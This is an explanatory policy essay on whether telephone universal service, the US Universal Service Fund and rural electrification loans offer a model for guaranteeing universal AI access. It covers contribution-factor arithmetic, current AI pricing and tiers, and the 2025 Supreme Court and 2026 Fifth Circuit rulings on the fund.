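# Universal service obligations and rural electrification as models for universal AI access

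## What is universal service, and why propose it for AI?

Universal AI access is the proposal that governments guarantee everyone the use of a capable AI system, as many governments once committed to bringing telephones and electricity to nearly every home. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) asks Congress to fund a monthly allowance of AI use for every American in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*. South Korea is about to open a free national service, according to Telecompaper's *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services on 15 December*.

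Universal service, the older policy behind this idea, means making a defined service available to everyone at an affordable price. Its law developed mostly around the telephone. A service is available if a household can get it wherever it is, including in places no company would choose to serve, and affordable if the household can pay the bill once it is connected. The service level is the quality and quantity of service guaranteed, such as a voice line with free emergency calls or broadband at a stated speed. European Union law promises a minimum set of services "of specified quality", according to *Universal Service Policies in the Context of National Broadband Plans* (Garcia Calvo, 2012), a survey for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In the United States, USAC's *Universal Service* describes a "baseline level" of telecommunications service for all. USAC, the Universal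 Service Administrative Company, is the private non-profit that handles the American program's money. Garcia Calvo lists access for disabled people as a separate goal, while European law includes it in the minimum set.

Universal service obligations have limits, despite the name. In Britain, at the time of Garcia Calvo's survey, at least one carrier had to meet every reasonable request for a fixed line, but the customer paid any installation cost above £3,400. The required level of service can also change. US law describes it as "an evolving level", which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, must revise from time to time.

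In telecommunications, "universal access" usually means something weaker than "universal service." The World Bank's *Telecommunications Universal Access / Universal Service* uses "universal access" for public facilities such as payphones and community internet terminals, and "universal service" for connections to individuals and their premises. By that usage, a chatbot on a library computer would be universal access, and Frazier's personal allowance would be universal service.

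### Duties, funds and loans

Governments have three main instruments for this, and each puts the cost on different people.

One form of universal service is a duty on a provider, called a universal service obligation. Royal Mail, for example, must deliver to homes and businesses throughout the United Kingdom at affordable and uniform prices, according to the regulator Ofcom's *Call for input* (2025). A uniform price implies a cross-subsidy, in which someone sending a letter across town pays more than it costs to deliver so that someone sending one to a remote island can pay less. This works as long as there are enough letters that are cheap to deliver. The number of letters has halved in a decade, the cost of each has gone up, and Ofcom sees a material risk to the whole service. Regulators try other measures before imposing such duties. In Ireland, the duties generally apply only after providers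 have failed to deliver and other public measures have run out, according to ComReg's *Universal Service Obligations*.

A fund collects money from one source and pays it to providers or users. Lifeline, a US program, takes up to $9.25 a month off a qualifying household's phone or internet bill, or up to $34.25 on Tribal lands, according to USAC's *About Lifeline*. The household still deals with an ordinary phone company, and the discount is paid for by the Universal Service Fund (USF), which the FCC oversees and telecommunications carriers pay into.

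Public credit can bring a new provider into existence. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) lends to electricity suppliers in rural areas where commercial capital is not available, for up to 35 years and, on some loans, at an eighth of a percentage point above the Treasury's rate. USDA's *Electric Infrastructure Loan & Loan Guarantee Program* lists cooperatives, which are non-profit utilities owned by their customers, among the eligible borrowers. The program descends from the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), the agency that began lending for rural power lines in 1935. Borrowers repay their loans, so the public bears the cost of the low interest rates and the risk of default but does not buy anyone's electricity.

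### Why markets leave people out

Networks cost more per customer where customers are farther apart. If a mile of line costs $1,000 a year to own and maintain, fifty customers along it must each cover $20, but two must each cover $500. Parsons and Stegeman (2021), in *The Economics of Subsidies to Rural Networks*, call this economies of density. They argue that every network, whether it carries power, water or telephone calls, reaches a point where customers are so few that service loses money without a subsidy. Much of the cost is construction. In FCC figures that they reproduce, capital costs make up 45% of the monthly cost of an average fiber connection and over 54% in rural areas. Two telecommunications trade associations helped pay for a much earlier version of the article, but its point about density is standard economics. Substitutes also matter, since a household beyond the water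 main can dig a well and one beyond the gas main can buy propane.

Low income is a separate problem from low population density. Even where a company can cover its costs at a fair price, some residents still can't afford it. The usual remedy is a discount for the customer, like Lifeline, rather than a subsidy for the line.

Universal service also benefits people who are already connected. When someone joins a telephone network, every existing subscriber gains a person to call, which economists call a network effect. Suppose a connection costs *c*, is worth *b* to the newcomer, and is worth *e* in total to existing subscribers. If the price equals the cost, the newcomer joins only if *b* is at least *c*, but the total benefit covers the cost whenever *b* + *e* is at least *c*. People whose own benefit falls between *c* − *e* and *c* therefore stay off the network even though the total benefit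 of their joining would exceed the cost. A subsidy of up to *e* could persuade them to join.

The network-effect argument for universal service is weaker than it looks. Garcia Calvo points out that markets capture much of the network effect on their own, as the spread of mobile phones showed, because companies earn revenue when existing subscribers call new ones. *On the simple welfare economics of network externalities* (Yannelis, 2001) finds that the argument generally supports subsidizing subscribers but fails when nearly everyone has joined. At that stage, others still benefit from each new connection, but that benefit no longer changes who ought to be connected. This is a problem for universal service, which exists to reach the last few percent of people.

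The remaining case for universal service is largely the social argument that people need a telephone to call an ambulance, find work or deal with the state, and that a society owes its members the means of taking part. Garcia Calvo gives this argument at least as much weight as the network effect in the history of the policy. She also mentions wider gains in productivity and growth, which she says are hard to quantify.

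### Which of these reasons carry over to AI

The density argument mostly does not apply to AI. Once a farmhouse has broadband, a model provider spends about as much to answer a question from it as from an apartment in Chicago. The computing happens in a data center elsewhere, and its cost depends on the length and difficulty of the work. A rural household without broadband still faces the old density problem, the high cost of running lines to scattered homes, but AI subsidies would not lower that cost.

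Rural electrification loans paid mainly for wires, and farmers then paid for their own electricity. With AI, most people already have the connections they need, so a government would instead be paying for use. Unlike spending on construction, that expense would be ongoing and would grow as people used AI more.

Network effects apply only weakly to AI. A telephone becomes more useful when other people get one, but a chatbot user gains very little when someone else gets a chatbot. Developers do benefit from having more users, through revenue and what they learn from use, but that gives them their own reason to recruit users and is no obvious reason for a subsidy. In Frazier's main examples, one person's access even works against somebody else. He imagines Maria, who runs a taqueria in Laredo, Texas, and whose landlord's attorney used AI to draft her eviction notice. If Maria gets a good model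 too, she gains and the landlord may lose. That can be a good reason to give her one, but it is a reason based on fairness and doesn't follow from the formula above.

The case for universal AI service therefore rests mainly on low income and social participation. In *Access to Generative AI*, Ziad Reslan, Kim Malfacini and Kevin Chen (2026) describe how a technology commonly begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people without it cannot take a meaningful part in society. They ask whether generative AI is on that path. The answer depends on how far courts, employers and public offices come to assume that everyone can use an AI system. The strength of the argument from low income depends on how much people can already get for free.

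### How people get AI now

People can get a lot from AI without paying. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lifted the limit on text chats for free users and moved them to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that the company kept limits on file uploads, images and other tools, along with what it calls "abuse guardrails". Frazier's example of Maria, whose free chatbot times out after five exchanges, was therefore already out of date for text chats with ChatGPT when he published his essay three weeks after the announcement.

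OpenAI sells subscriptions above the free tier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布：开放免费用户与ChatGPT文字畅聊* (2026) gave the August prices as $8 a month for the cheapest plan and $20 or more for plans that included Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family. By autumn OpenAI had three further plans at $100, $200 and $500 (*About ChatGPT Pro tiers*). Each allowed more use than the one below it, and only the $500 plan included an option named Astra Ultrafast. A subscription fixes the price but lets the company change the amount of use. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that OpenAI halved the usage on its $200 plan from 30 October without changing the price. OpenAI explains the cut by saying that its models have become more efficient.

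Businesses and programmers often pay by the token instead. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, and companies count both input and output tokens. Metering matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, rereading files and their own earlier work as they go. The table applies the August prices from 凤凰网 to two invented workloads: a chat exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and an agent's job with 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

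| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | One chat exchange | One agent job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.0008 | $0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $0.008 | $6.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $0.02 | $16 |

On these assumptions, an allowance the size of the Lifeline discount, $9.25 a month, would buy more than 11,000 exchanges with Luna but not a single agent job on Sol. A token floor (a publicly funded minimum allowance of AI use for every person) could therefore be generous or nearly worthless at the same cost, depending on the service level it provides.

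Users with money also feel the shortage, mainly when they use agents. Frazier cites a Microsoft estimate that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* reported that OpenAI has begun testing a single allowance for chat and agent work, which could bring heavy users to their limits sooner. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the British writer James O'Malley (2026) says he ran short so often that he considered asking for tokens for Christmas. He describes himself as comfortably middle-class, and his complaint is about how much AI he can use, which a free chatbot does not resolve.

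Some people avoid metered service altogether by running an open-weight model on their own machines. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so others can run it themselves or rent it from any company that hosts it. Running your own copy is the closest AI equivalent to a private well. The user still pays for hardware and electricity, and the largest open-weight models need far more hardware than a household owns, but the developer cannot recall a downloaded copy.

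At the other end are models that the public cannot get at any price, at least for a while. Laboratories use some models internally before releasing them, and some they never release. They provide others to selected partners. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave Sol to about 20 organizations approved by the US government in June 2026. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, and by early August its paying subscribers had the model. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that earlier in June OpenAI's rival Anthropic took two new models offline days after their release, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The partner arrangement continued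 after the summer's disputes. *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, in The Information, describes a "trusted partner" program that gives companies the most advanced models before the public has them. Guaranteeing the public access to whatever is on general sale would not remove that head start.

### The claim about power

Power concentration means that a few people, firms or officials gain control over others who cannot check or escape it. The larger claim for universal access is that it would counter this. Frazier argues that without a guaranteed minimum, the United States may become a "tokenocracy", where justice, opportunity and self-government go to those with the largest AI budgets. He argues that an AI allowance for everyone would keep ordinary people able to contest an eviction, run a business and govern themselves. This argument concerns the gap between users, and it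 is less clear whether an allowance would give them any hold over the companies that build the models, set the terms and can withdraw the service. Frazier recognizes this problem and wants any certified provider to accept his tokens, because a single private supplier could produce another kind of tokenocracy. History gives some reason to worry about suppliers. Felix Chen and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Chen & Kshirsagar on Who Will Benefit from GenAI Infrastructure* (2026), find that societies captured the gains from past infrastructure booms when the assets outlasted their builders and regulation stopped concentrated owners from taking the surplus. Giving every citizen a monthly allowance would not guarantee either condition.

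## How does the telephone Universal Service Fund work?

For most of the twentieth century, Americans paid for universal telephone service through their phone rates, with no separate charge. The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and told it to make communications services available, "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States", at reasonable charges. AT&T ran most of the telephone network as a regulated monopoly, and the FCC and its state counterparts used their control over rates to shift costs from some customers to others. Justice Elena Kagan explains in her majority opinion for the Supreme Court in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) that long-distance rates subsidized local ones, business rates subsidized home ones, and city rates subsidized rural ones. In her example, a New York City brokerage that made heavy use of long distance helped pay for the local service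 of homeowners in Fishkill, a small town up the Hudson.

### From hidden subsidies to an open charge

Overcharging some customers to help others works only while the overcharged customers have no other supplier. Suppose a minute of long distance costs AT&T 10 cents and regulators set the price at 25 cents, leaving 15 cents to subsidize local lines. A new company that carries only long-distance calls has no local lines to support, so it can charge 15 cents a minute and still make money. If AT&T matches that price, it has only 5 cents a minute left for local lines. If it doesn't, it loses the customer and the whole subsidy from those calls. New America's *What Is the Universal Service Fund?* (2024), an explainer from a Washington think tank, says the break-up of AT&T in the early 1980s and later deregulation made the old system unsustainable.

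If all long-distance companies must pay an open charge into a common fund, none can undercut the others by declining to support Fishkill. In the 1980s the FCC began collecting such payments from long-distance carriers and passing them to carriers in high-cost areas. It also started Lifeline, the discount for low-income customers. At first each company's payment depended on its number of subscribers, according to *Bridging the Gap*, a report from New America's Open Technology Institute (Dine and Panjwani, 2025).

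Congress completed the change in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act replaced the subsidies hidden in phone rates with explicit payments, and it added schools, libraries and rural health care to the list of beneficiaries. Every carrier that provides interstate telecommunications must contribute. Congress required contributions to be "sufficient" to support the programs, but set no amount or rate. The FCC works out how much money the programs need and sets a rate that will raise it. With an ordinary tax, by contrast, the legislature fixes the rate, and the revenue rises and falls with the economy.

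### The four programs

The USF has four main programs. The amounts below are the support USAC authorized in 2025, about $8.45 billion in total, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026).

| Program | Who benefits | What the fund pays | 2025 support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High Cost | People in rural and other expensive areas | Payments to carriers that build and run networks there | $4.55 billion |
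| E-Rate | Schools and libraries | 20% to 90% of the cost of internet service and equipment such as Wi-Fi | $2.38 billion |
| Lifeline | Low-income households | Usually $9.25 a month off a phone or internet bill | $0.92 billion |
| Rural Health Care | Rural hospitals and clinics | 65% of internet costs or, for telecommunications, the gap between rural and urban rates | $0.60 billion |

The fund generally pays carriers, whoever the beneficiary is. Sarah Harris, who argued the 2025 Supreme Court case for the government, described a system that charges carriers a fee and then reimburses the carriers that serve the programs. The programs differ in who chooses which carrier is paid.

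The High Cost program pays companies to serve particular areas so that rural customers can get service at prices comparable to those in cities. Customers don't receive a voucher that they could use with another provider. Much of the money now supports broadband construction. In 2024, New America described the target as areas without fixed service of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads.

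A carrier receives the $9.25 Lifeline subsidy only while a qualifying household is its customer. If the household moves to another participating company, that company receives the subsidy instead.

E-Rate and Rural Health Care also tie support to the user, in this case an institution. A school with a 90% discount pays $100 of a $1,000 internet bill, while one with a 20% discount pays $800. Poorer and more rural schools get larger discounts, so they have less reason to look for a cheaper supplier. The telecommunications part of Rural Health Care instead covers the difference between rural and urban prices. If a connection costs $900 a month at a remote clinic and $300 in the nearest city, the fund pays $600.

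Frazier's proposed AI allowance most resembles Lifeline, since people could spend it with any certified provider. But Lifeline receives only about 11% of USF support. High Cost receives 54%, and it addresses the difficulty of serving sparsely populated areas, which is mostly not a problem for AI.

### How the FCC calculates the charge

The contribution factor is the percentage that carriers must pay, and its formula is short:

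contribution factor = projected fund expenses ÷ projected contributing revenue

Expenses include the subsidies and the cost of running the programs. The revenue is what carriers expect to collect from customers for interstate and international telecommunications. Carriers send USAC their forecasts four times a year. USAC adds them up, projects the fund's expenses, and submits both figures to the FCC, which may revise them. The FCC then publishes a proposed factor, which takes effect if the FCC does not act within 14 days.

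For the fourth quarter of 2025, USAC projected expenses of $2.25 billion, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026). The contribution factor was 38.1%. Dividing $2.25 billion by 0.381 gives a contribution base of roughly $5.9 billion for the three months. The Fifth Circuit's ruling threw out that quarter's factor because of doubts about USAC's legal status.

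The official calculation makes some small adjustments, which the FCC's *Proposed Fourth Quarter 2025 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025) sets out. The FCC first used $100 million of unspent E-Rate money to reduce the amount it had to raise to $2.153 billion. Administration accounted for about 3.5% of that. Carriers expected to collect $7.870 billion, but this included the universal service charges on their customers' bills. To avoid charging carriers on the charge itself, the FCC subtracted the $2.153 billion. It then took off another 1% for contributions that carriers would fail to pay:

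($7.870 billion − $2.153 billion) × 0.99 = $5.660 billion

$2.153 billion ÷ $5.660 billion = 38.05%, which the FCC rounds up to 38.1%

USAC makes a similar correction to each carrier's bill through a discount called the circularity factor, which was about 27.5% that quarter. A carrier that reported $1 million in revenue therefore owed 38.1% of about $725,000, or roughly $276,000. Like a sales tax, the contribution factor is a percentage of the price before the charge, so the payment was a smaller share, about 28%, of everything the carrier collected.

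Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so carriers report their actual revenue the following April. According to USAC's *Quarterly Contribution Base for the Fourth Quarter 2026* (2026), a carrier that forecast too much revenue gets a refund based on the average of the year's two lowest contribution factors, while one that forecast too little pays the difference at the average of the two highest. For 2025, those averages were 36.15% and 37.35%. A carrier that underestimated its revenue by the same amount every quarter therefore paid slightly more in total than if it had forecast correctly.

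### What happens when the base shrinks

If the programs cost the same but the contribution base falls by 10%, the factor has to rise by a ninth (1 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.11) to raise the same amount of money. In the 2025 example, it would go from 38.1% to about 42.3%.

The effect is larger if the 10% fall is in the revenue that carriers report. Reported revenue would drop from $7.870 billion to $7.083 billion, but the FCC would still subtract the full $2.153 billion before dividing. That would leave an adjusted base of $4.881 billion and a factor of about 44%.

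The next year was much the same. The table combines the 2025 calculation with the FCC's *Proposed First Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025) and *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026), and USAC's revenue figure for the last quarter of 2026. The final amount to be raised is estimated by working backward from the 42.0% factor that USAC (2026) announced in September.

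| Quarter | Amount to be raised | Revenue carriers expected | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2025 | $2.153 billion | $7.870 billion | 38.1% |
| January–March 2026 | $2.061 billion | $7.604 billion | 37.6% |
| July–September 2026 | $2.003 billion | $7.222 billion | 38.8% |
| October–December 2026 | about $2.03 billion | $6.910 billion | 42.0% |

Between the first and last rows, the amount to be raised fell by about 6%, but expected revenue fell by 12%, so the factor rose.

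In late November, USAC (2026) announced a proposed contribution factor of 48.3% for the first quarter of 2027. Neenan (2026) reported in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* that it is the third record in a row. Five years earlier, the factor was 25.2%.

The latest jump probably came from both falling revenue and an increase in the amount the FCC needed to raise. If that amount had stayed near $2.03 billion, reported revenue would have had to fall by about 9% in one quarter to produce a factor of 48.3%, compared with a fall of about 4% the quarter before.

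Unspent money can also temporarily offset an increase in the factor. Broadband Breakfast reported that the analyst Billy Jack Gregg had projected a factor of 42.3% for the third quarter of 2026. The FCC then applied $125 million in unspent E-Rate funds, and the factor was 38.8%. By Gregg's count, the agency had reduced projected demand in eight of the previous thirteen quarters, by a total of $632.4 million, and increased it once, by $219.2 million. These reductions lower the charge for a quarter but do not stop the base from shrinking.

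### Why the base is shrinking

The fund now mostly pays for broadband, but its money comes from telephone service. Contributions are based on part of the revenue from landlines, mobile calls, internet phone service and paging, and exclude revenue from home and business broadband and mobile data plans. This mismatch was much smaller when the FCC designed the formula in 1997, because the programs then mainly supported telephone service. In 2011 the FCC shifted the fund toward broadband without adding broadband revenue to the formula.

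Dine and Panjwani find that spending on the programs peaked at $11.6 billion in 2012 and had fallen to $8.33 billion by 2023, both in 2023 dollars. They also object to describing the industry's revenue as having "collapsed". Companies report less telecommunications revenue to the FCC, but their other revenue, including broadband, has grown steadily. Dine and Panjwani are not neutral, since they want a larger fund and a broader base, but the official figures fit their explanation of the rising factor better than they fit an explanation based on runaway spending.

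The AT&T cross-subsidy failed because customers could move to a company that did not have to support local service. The explicit fund closed off that route by charging all telephone companies. Customers can still leave the base by replacing telephone service with something the FCC does not charge, such as a messaging app that runs over their broadband connection. As they leave, the factor rises for those who remain, which gives them more reason to leave too. It is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from this feedback, since people had plenty of other reasons to stop making phone calls.

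In 2001 the FCC recognized that it needed to revisit the contribution system in light of market trends. It opened further inquiries in 2002, 2006 and 2012, and in 2014 it asked a joint federal-state body for a recommendation. It also adopted interim rules for mobile and internet phone companies, but by August 2025 it had not taken final action on a new system. Broadening the contribution base would put a charge on some business that currently pays nothing. If that business is broadband, the charge could raise the price of a service the fund is trying to make affordable.

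### Who ends up paying

Carriers owe the contribution even when customers don't pay their bills. The FCC allows carriers to recover the cost from customers but does not require it. About 82% of contributors do, usually through a separate charge on the bill labeled something like "USF Recovery". That charge may not exceed the contribution factor multiplied by the interstate telecommunications charges on the bill.

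For most people this charge is far less than 48.3% of the bill. On a $60 mobile plan in which $8 counts as interstate telephone service, the carrier could add $3.86 at the new factor. An office that spent $1,000 on interstate calls could pay an extra $483. A household that buys only broadband does not pay the charge, even if the fund helped to build its line.

Dine and Panjwani therefore argue that the factor is a poor measure of what consumers pay. They cite an FCC figure for the fund's cost per American household. Adjusted for inflation, this figure has fallen since 2012, and in 2023 it was at its second-lowest level since 2000. This is good evidence that the fund has not become a heavier burden on the country as a whole. It shows little about how that burden is divided, because the average can fall while people who still rely on telephone calls pay more. The FCC also warns that the figure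 does not represent what households see on their bills.

Companies also contribute unevenly. A small carrier may get much of its revenue from telephone service, while a national wireless company gets most of its revenue from services outside the contribution base. The small carrier then contributes a larger share of its total revenue, even if the two compete for the same customers.

A carrier with mostly international business can owe the fund more than it earns from interstate service. The FCC excludes a carrier's international revenue if interstate service makes up less than 12% of the combined total. A carrier with $15 of interstate revenue and $85 of international revenue, before any universal service charge, is above that threshold, so it contributes on the full $100. At a contribution factor of 38.1%, it owes $38.10, more than twice its interstate revenue. The FCC acknowledges that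 such cases can arise now that the factor is above 12%, and it invites affected carriers to ask for a waiver.

Many customers can see how much the fund costs them, which they could not do with the old cross-subsidy. Dine and Panjwani think this makes policymakers especially reluctant to expand the programs. In 2011 the FCC said support should be "sufficient but not excessive", although Congress had asked only that it be sufficient. When Congress wanted to spend much more on broadband in 2021, it authorized $65 billion separately and did not change the fund's contribution formula.

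## What have the courts allowed a universal service fund to do?

Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, has argued in court since 2022 that the Universal Service Fund is unlawful. It lost in the Supreme Court in June 2025. In October 2026 it won in a lower court with a different argument, about who runs the fund, and the FCC has asked for a rehearing. If Congress set up a similar fund for AI access, it would have to take both decisions into account.

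### How much power Congress can give away

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Courts infer that Congress may not pass that power to anyone else, a rule known as the nondelegation doctrine. But no statute can settle every detail, so agencies have some choices to make. Since a tariff case in 1928, the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. To meet this test, Congress must state its general policy and the limits of the agency's authority clearly enough for a court to tell whether the agency has followed them.

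If Congress told the FCC to charge phone companies whatever it liked and spend the money well, a judge would have no standard to check the FCC against. But if Congress told it to charge enough to pay for phone discounts for poor households, a judge could check who received the discounts and whether the FCC had raised more than they cost.

The test is lenient, and by the Supreme Court's count only two laws have ever failed it, both in 1935. One let the president ban certain oil shipments without giving him any criterion, and the other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for entire industries. The Court has upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", which gives the regulator a lot of discretion. But the justices expect a law to provide more guidance when it grants more power. An agency needs less guidance to define a type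 of grain elevator than to make decisions that affect the whole economy.

A second rule is that private bodies may advise the government, as long as the government makes the decisions. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a replacement, under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

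### The 2025 case

Consumers' Research, a phone company and several consumers first challenged the 25.2% contribution factor for early 2022. They asked the FCC to set it at zero, then sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A three-judge panel sided with the FCC, but the full court overruled the panel in July 2024. Judge Andrew Oldham, writing for the majority, expressed doubts about Congress's grant of power to the FCC and about the FCC's reliance on USAC. The majority held that the combination was unconstitutional, without deciding whether either was unconstitutional alone. Seven judges dissented, three of them Republican nominees, as Fortune (2024) reported.

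In the Supreme Court, the challengers mainly argued that contributions are taxes, and that when Congress passes a law to raise revenue, it must set the rate or at least cap the total.

Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, replied that the Court had twice refused to create a special rule for taxes, in 1928 and in 1989. She added that such a rule would invalidate many other laws. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, charges the regional reserve banks an amount "sufficient" to cover its costs, and the statute sets no figure. Banks pay for federal deposit insurance under a similar arrangement. The challengers argued that their rule would spare those laws because the charges are fees, which people pay in return for a benefit, rather than taxes. Kagan thought that distinction too hard to draw, because phone companies pay into the fund but also receive subsidies from it and benefit from a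 network that reaches everyone.

Her other objection was that a numerical cap may not restrain the agency. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would satisfy the challengers and still leave the FCC free to do almost anything.

Kagan reads the requirement that contributions be "sufficient" as a limit on the FCC. The word sets a minimum, because the money must pay for the programs, but also a maximum. For example, a friend who is asked to order sufficient food for five people and orders 500 boxes of pizza has not followed the instruction.

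That only works if it is clear what the money is for, and for this Kagan relied on the rest of the statute. Congress named the groups that the four programs serve. It also limited the services, which in her reading must be essential, affordable and already in use by most households. The FCC may change the list as technology changes, but each new service must meet the same conditions.

Kagan offered the fund's spending as evidence that these limits work. In constant dollars, carriers paid $7.4 billion in 1999 and $8.4 billion in 2024. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, started from 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled. Kagan's baseline is better because some of the programs were barely running in 1998. Even so, spending could have stayed steady as much because commissioners were cautious as because the statute constrained them.

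The Court applied the coal cases to USAC. The FCC appoints USAC's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy, and anyone who objects to a USAC decision can have the FCC consider the matter afresh. The challengers called the FCC's review of USAC's projections a rubber stamp. Kagan answered that it doesn't matter how often the FCC approves them, provided nothing takes effect without its approval. She also rejected the Fifth Circuit's combination theory, reasoning that Congress had not given legislative power to the FCC, that the FCC had not given governmental power to USAC, and that combining two lawful arrangements did not make them unlawful.

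### The dissent and the open questions

Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, saw taxation as different from other powers. As far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax without a rate set by Congress, except for some old property taxes where Congress capped the total. He thought fees were a poor comparison because the cost of the service limits what the government can charge.

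Gorsuch also had a good argument about the text. Congress wrote that the FCC "shall consider" whether a service is essential and widely used. Since 1997 the FCC had read this to mean that it must consider each criterion but need not satisfy them all. Kagan treated them all as requirements. That gave the majority its firm limits, but Gorsuch warned that it could also make existing programs illegal. In 2017, for example, the FCC funded rural broadband at speeds it admitted most households did not yet buy.

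Gorsuch saw political value in a numerical cap, because even an absurd one of $5 trillion would force members of Congress to explain to voters why they had supported it. He asked readers to imagine a tax on medicines, at whatever "just and reasonable" rate officials chose, to fund "an evolving level" of health coverage for all. He meant this as a warning, but someone might draft an AI access fund in similar terms.

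Two members of the majority wrote separately. Justice Brett Kavanaugh would be more worried if the FCC were an independent agency, one whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss, because voters could not then hold any elected official responsible for its decisions. He tended to think the FCC is not independent. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains any separate rule against delegating power to private parties.

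The Court did not rule on part of the statute. Two provisions let the FCC support "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers without applying the usual conditions. Kagan said in a footnote that the challengers had made no specific argument against them. Gorsuch took this to mean that the majority was unwilling to defend them, and noted that the challengers could bring another challenge. The FCC has used these provisions to pay for internet access in schools and libraries, so much of the E-Rate program depends on them.

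### The 2026 ruling on USAC

Consumers' Research renewed its challenge on 1 October 2025, this time against the 38.1% factor that took effect that day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Appeals Court Grants FCC Request to Pause USF Challenge*. The new panel included Oldham, who wrote the 2024 opinion. Judge Edith Brown Clement (2026) wrote for the panel in *Consumers’ Research versus Federal Communications Commission* on 15 October 2026 and decided only whether the FCC had the authority to create USAC.

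The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 allows an agency to set up a corporation "to act as an agency" only under a law "specifically authorizing the action", as quoted in *If at First You Don't Succeed* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley. The court therefore had to decide whether USAC acts as an agency and, if so, whether Congress had specifically authorized it.

The FCC argued that USAC only advises it on the fund's expenses and revenue. The judges concluded that USAC is the FCC's instrument for running the fund. USAC handles the money, and its committees make decisions about applications and audits.

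The FCC relied partly on its general powers under the Communications Act for authority to create USAC. *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (Lide and Stokes, 2026) lists two other sources of authority that the court rejected. Congress had once approved a role in Lifeline for a different body, the National Exchange Carrier Association, and it had later used USAC to run two temporary programs during the pandemic. *What the Fifth Circuit’s USAC Ruling Does, and What It Does Not* (Miner, 2026) reports that the judges were "loath to conclude" that Congress had thereby approved USAC as permanent administrator of the whole fund.

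The court threw out the contribution factor because the FCC had based it on USAC's projections. The immediate effect was small, since that factor had expired more than nine months earlier and the judges did not order refunds or tell USAC to stop work. Miner, who runs technology for a school district, stresses how narrow the order is, but the court's reasoning is much broader. Lide and Stokes see no reason it would not apply to later factors, and Consumers' Research has challenged every factor since the Supreme Court's decision.

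### How the two rulings fit together

The two rulings can both be right, because the Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution allows the FCC to use USAC as it does, while the Fifth Circuit considered whether Congress had ever authorized its creation. Gorsuch noted in his 2025 dissent that no one was making a statutory argument against USAC, and Wiley's lawyers suggest that the dissent may have served as a roadmap for the new challenge.

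But the arrangement survived in 2025 because the FCC tightly controlled USAC. Kevin Taglang of the Benton Institute, whom Miner cites, observes that the same control now counts as evidence that USAC is an arm of the agency. If the FCC loosened that control to escape the 1945 law, it would weaken its constitutional defense.

*Courts Invalidate USAC* (2026), a post on the broadband consultant's blog POTs and PANs, calls the ruling hard to understand because USAC never acts on its own and the FCC fully controls it. That argument answers the 2025 challenge well but does not help much against this one. The post also says the FCC wanted a neutral non-profit to protect the fund from politics. That may have been sensible, but under the 1945 law the choice belonged to Congress.

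On 30 November 2026 the FCC asked all 17 judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. Consumer groups and NTCA, a trade association for rural broadband companies, also filed requests, according to *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator* (Neenan, 2026). As of 1 December, the mandate, the order that puts the ruling into effect, was due the following week. The FCC warned that it could disrupt the fund immediately. Federal appellate rules normally delay a mandate while a timely rehearing request is pending, so the date may slip. Given its 2024 decision, the full court is not clearly more likely to side with the FCC, but the FCC could still go to the Supreme Court.

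Wiley's lawyers call the ruling an existential threat to both USAC and the fund. That seems fair for USAC, but the fund could in principle survive. Congress could authorize USAC with one sentence of legislation, or the FCC could try to take over the work. Either would be hard to do quickly.

### What a law for an AI access fund would need

No court has ruled on a fund for AI access, so the requirements set out here are inferences from the two decisions.

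The FCC probably could not add AI to the existing fund on its own. Congress defined universal service as a level of "telecommunications services", and a model that answers questions is hard to describe as one. The provisions for "advanced" services might allow an exception for schools and libraries, but the Supreme Court declined to endorse those provisions. A program for the general public would almost certainly need a new statute.

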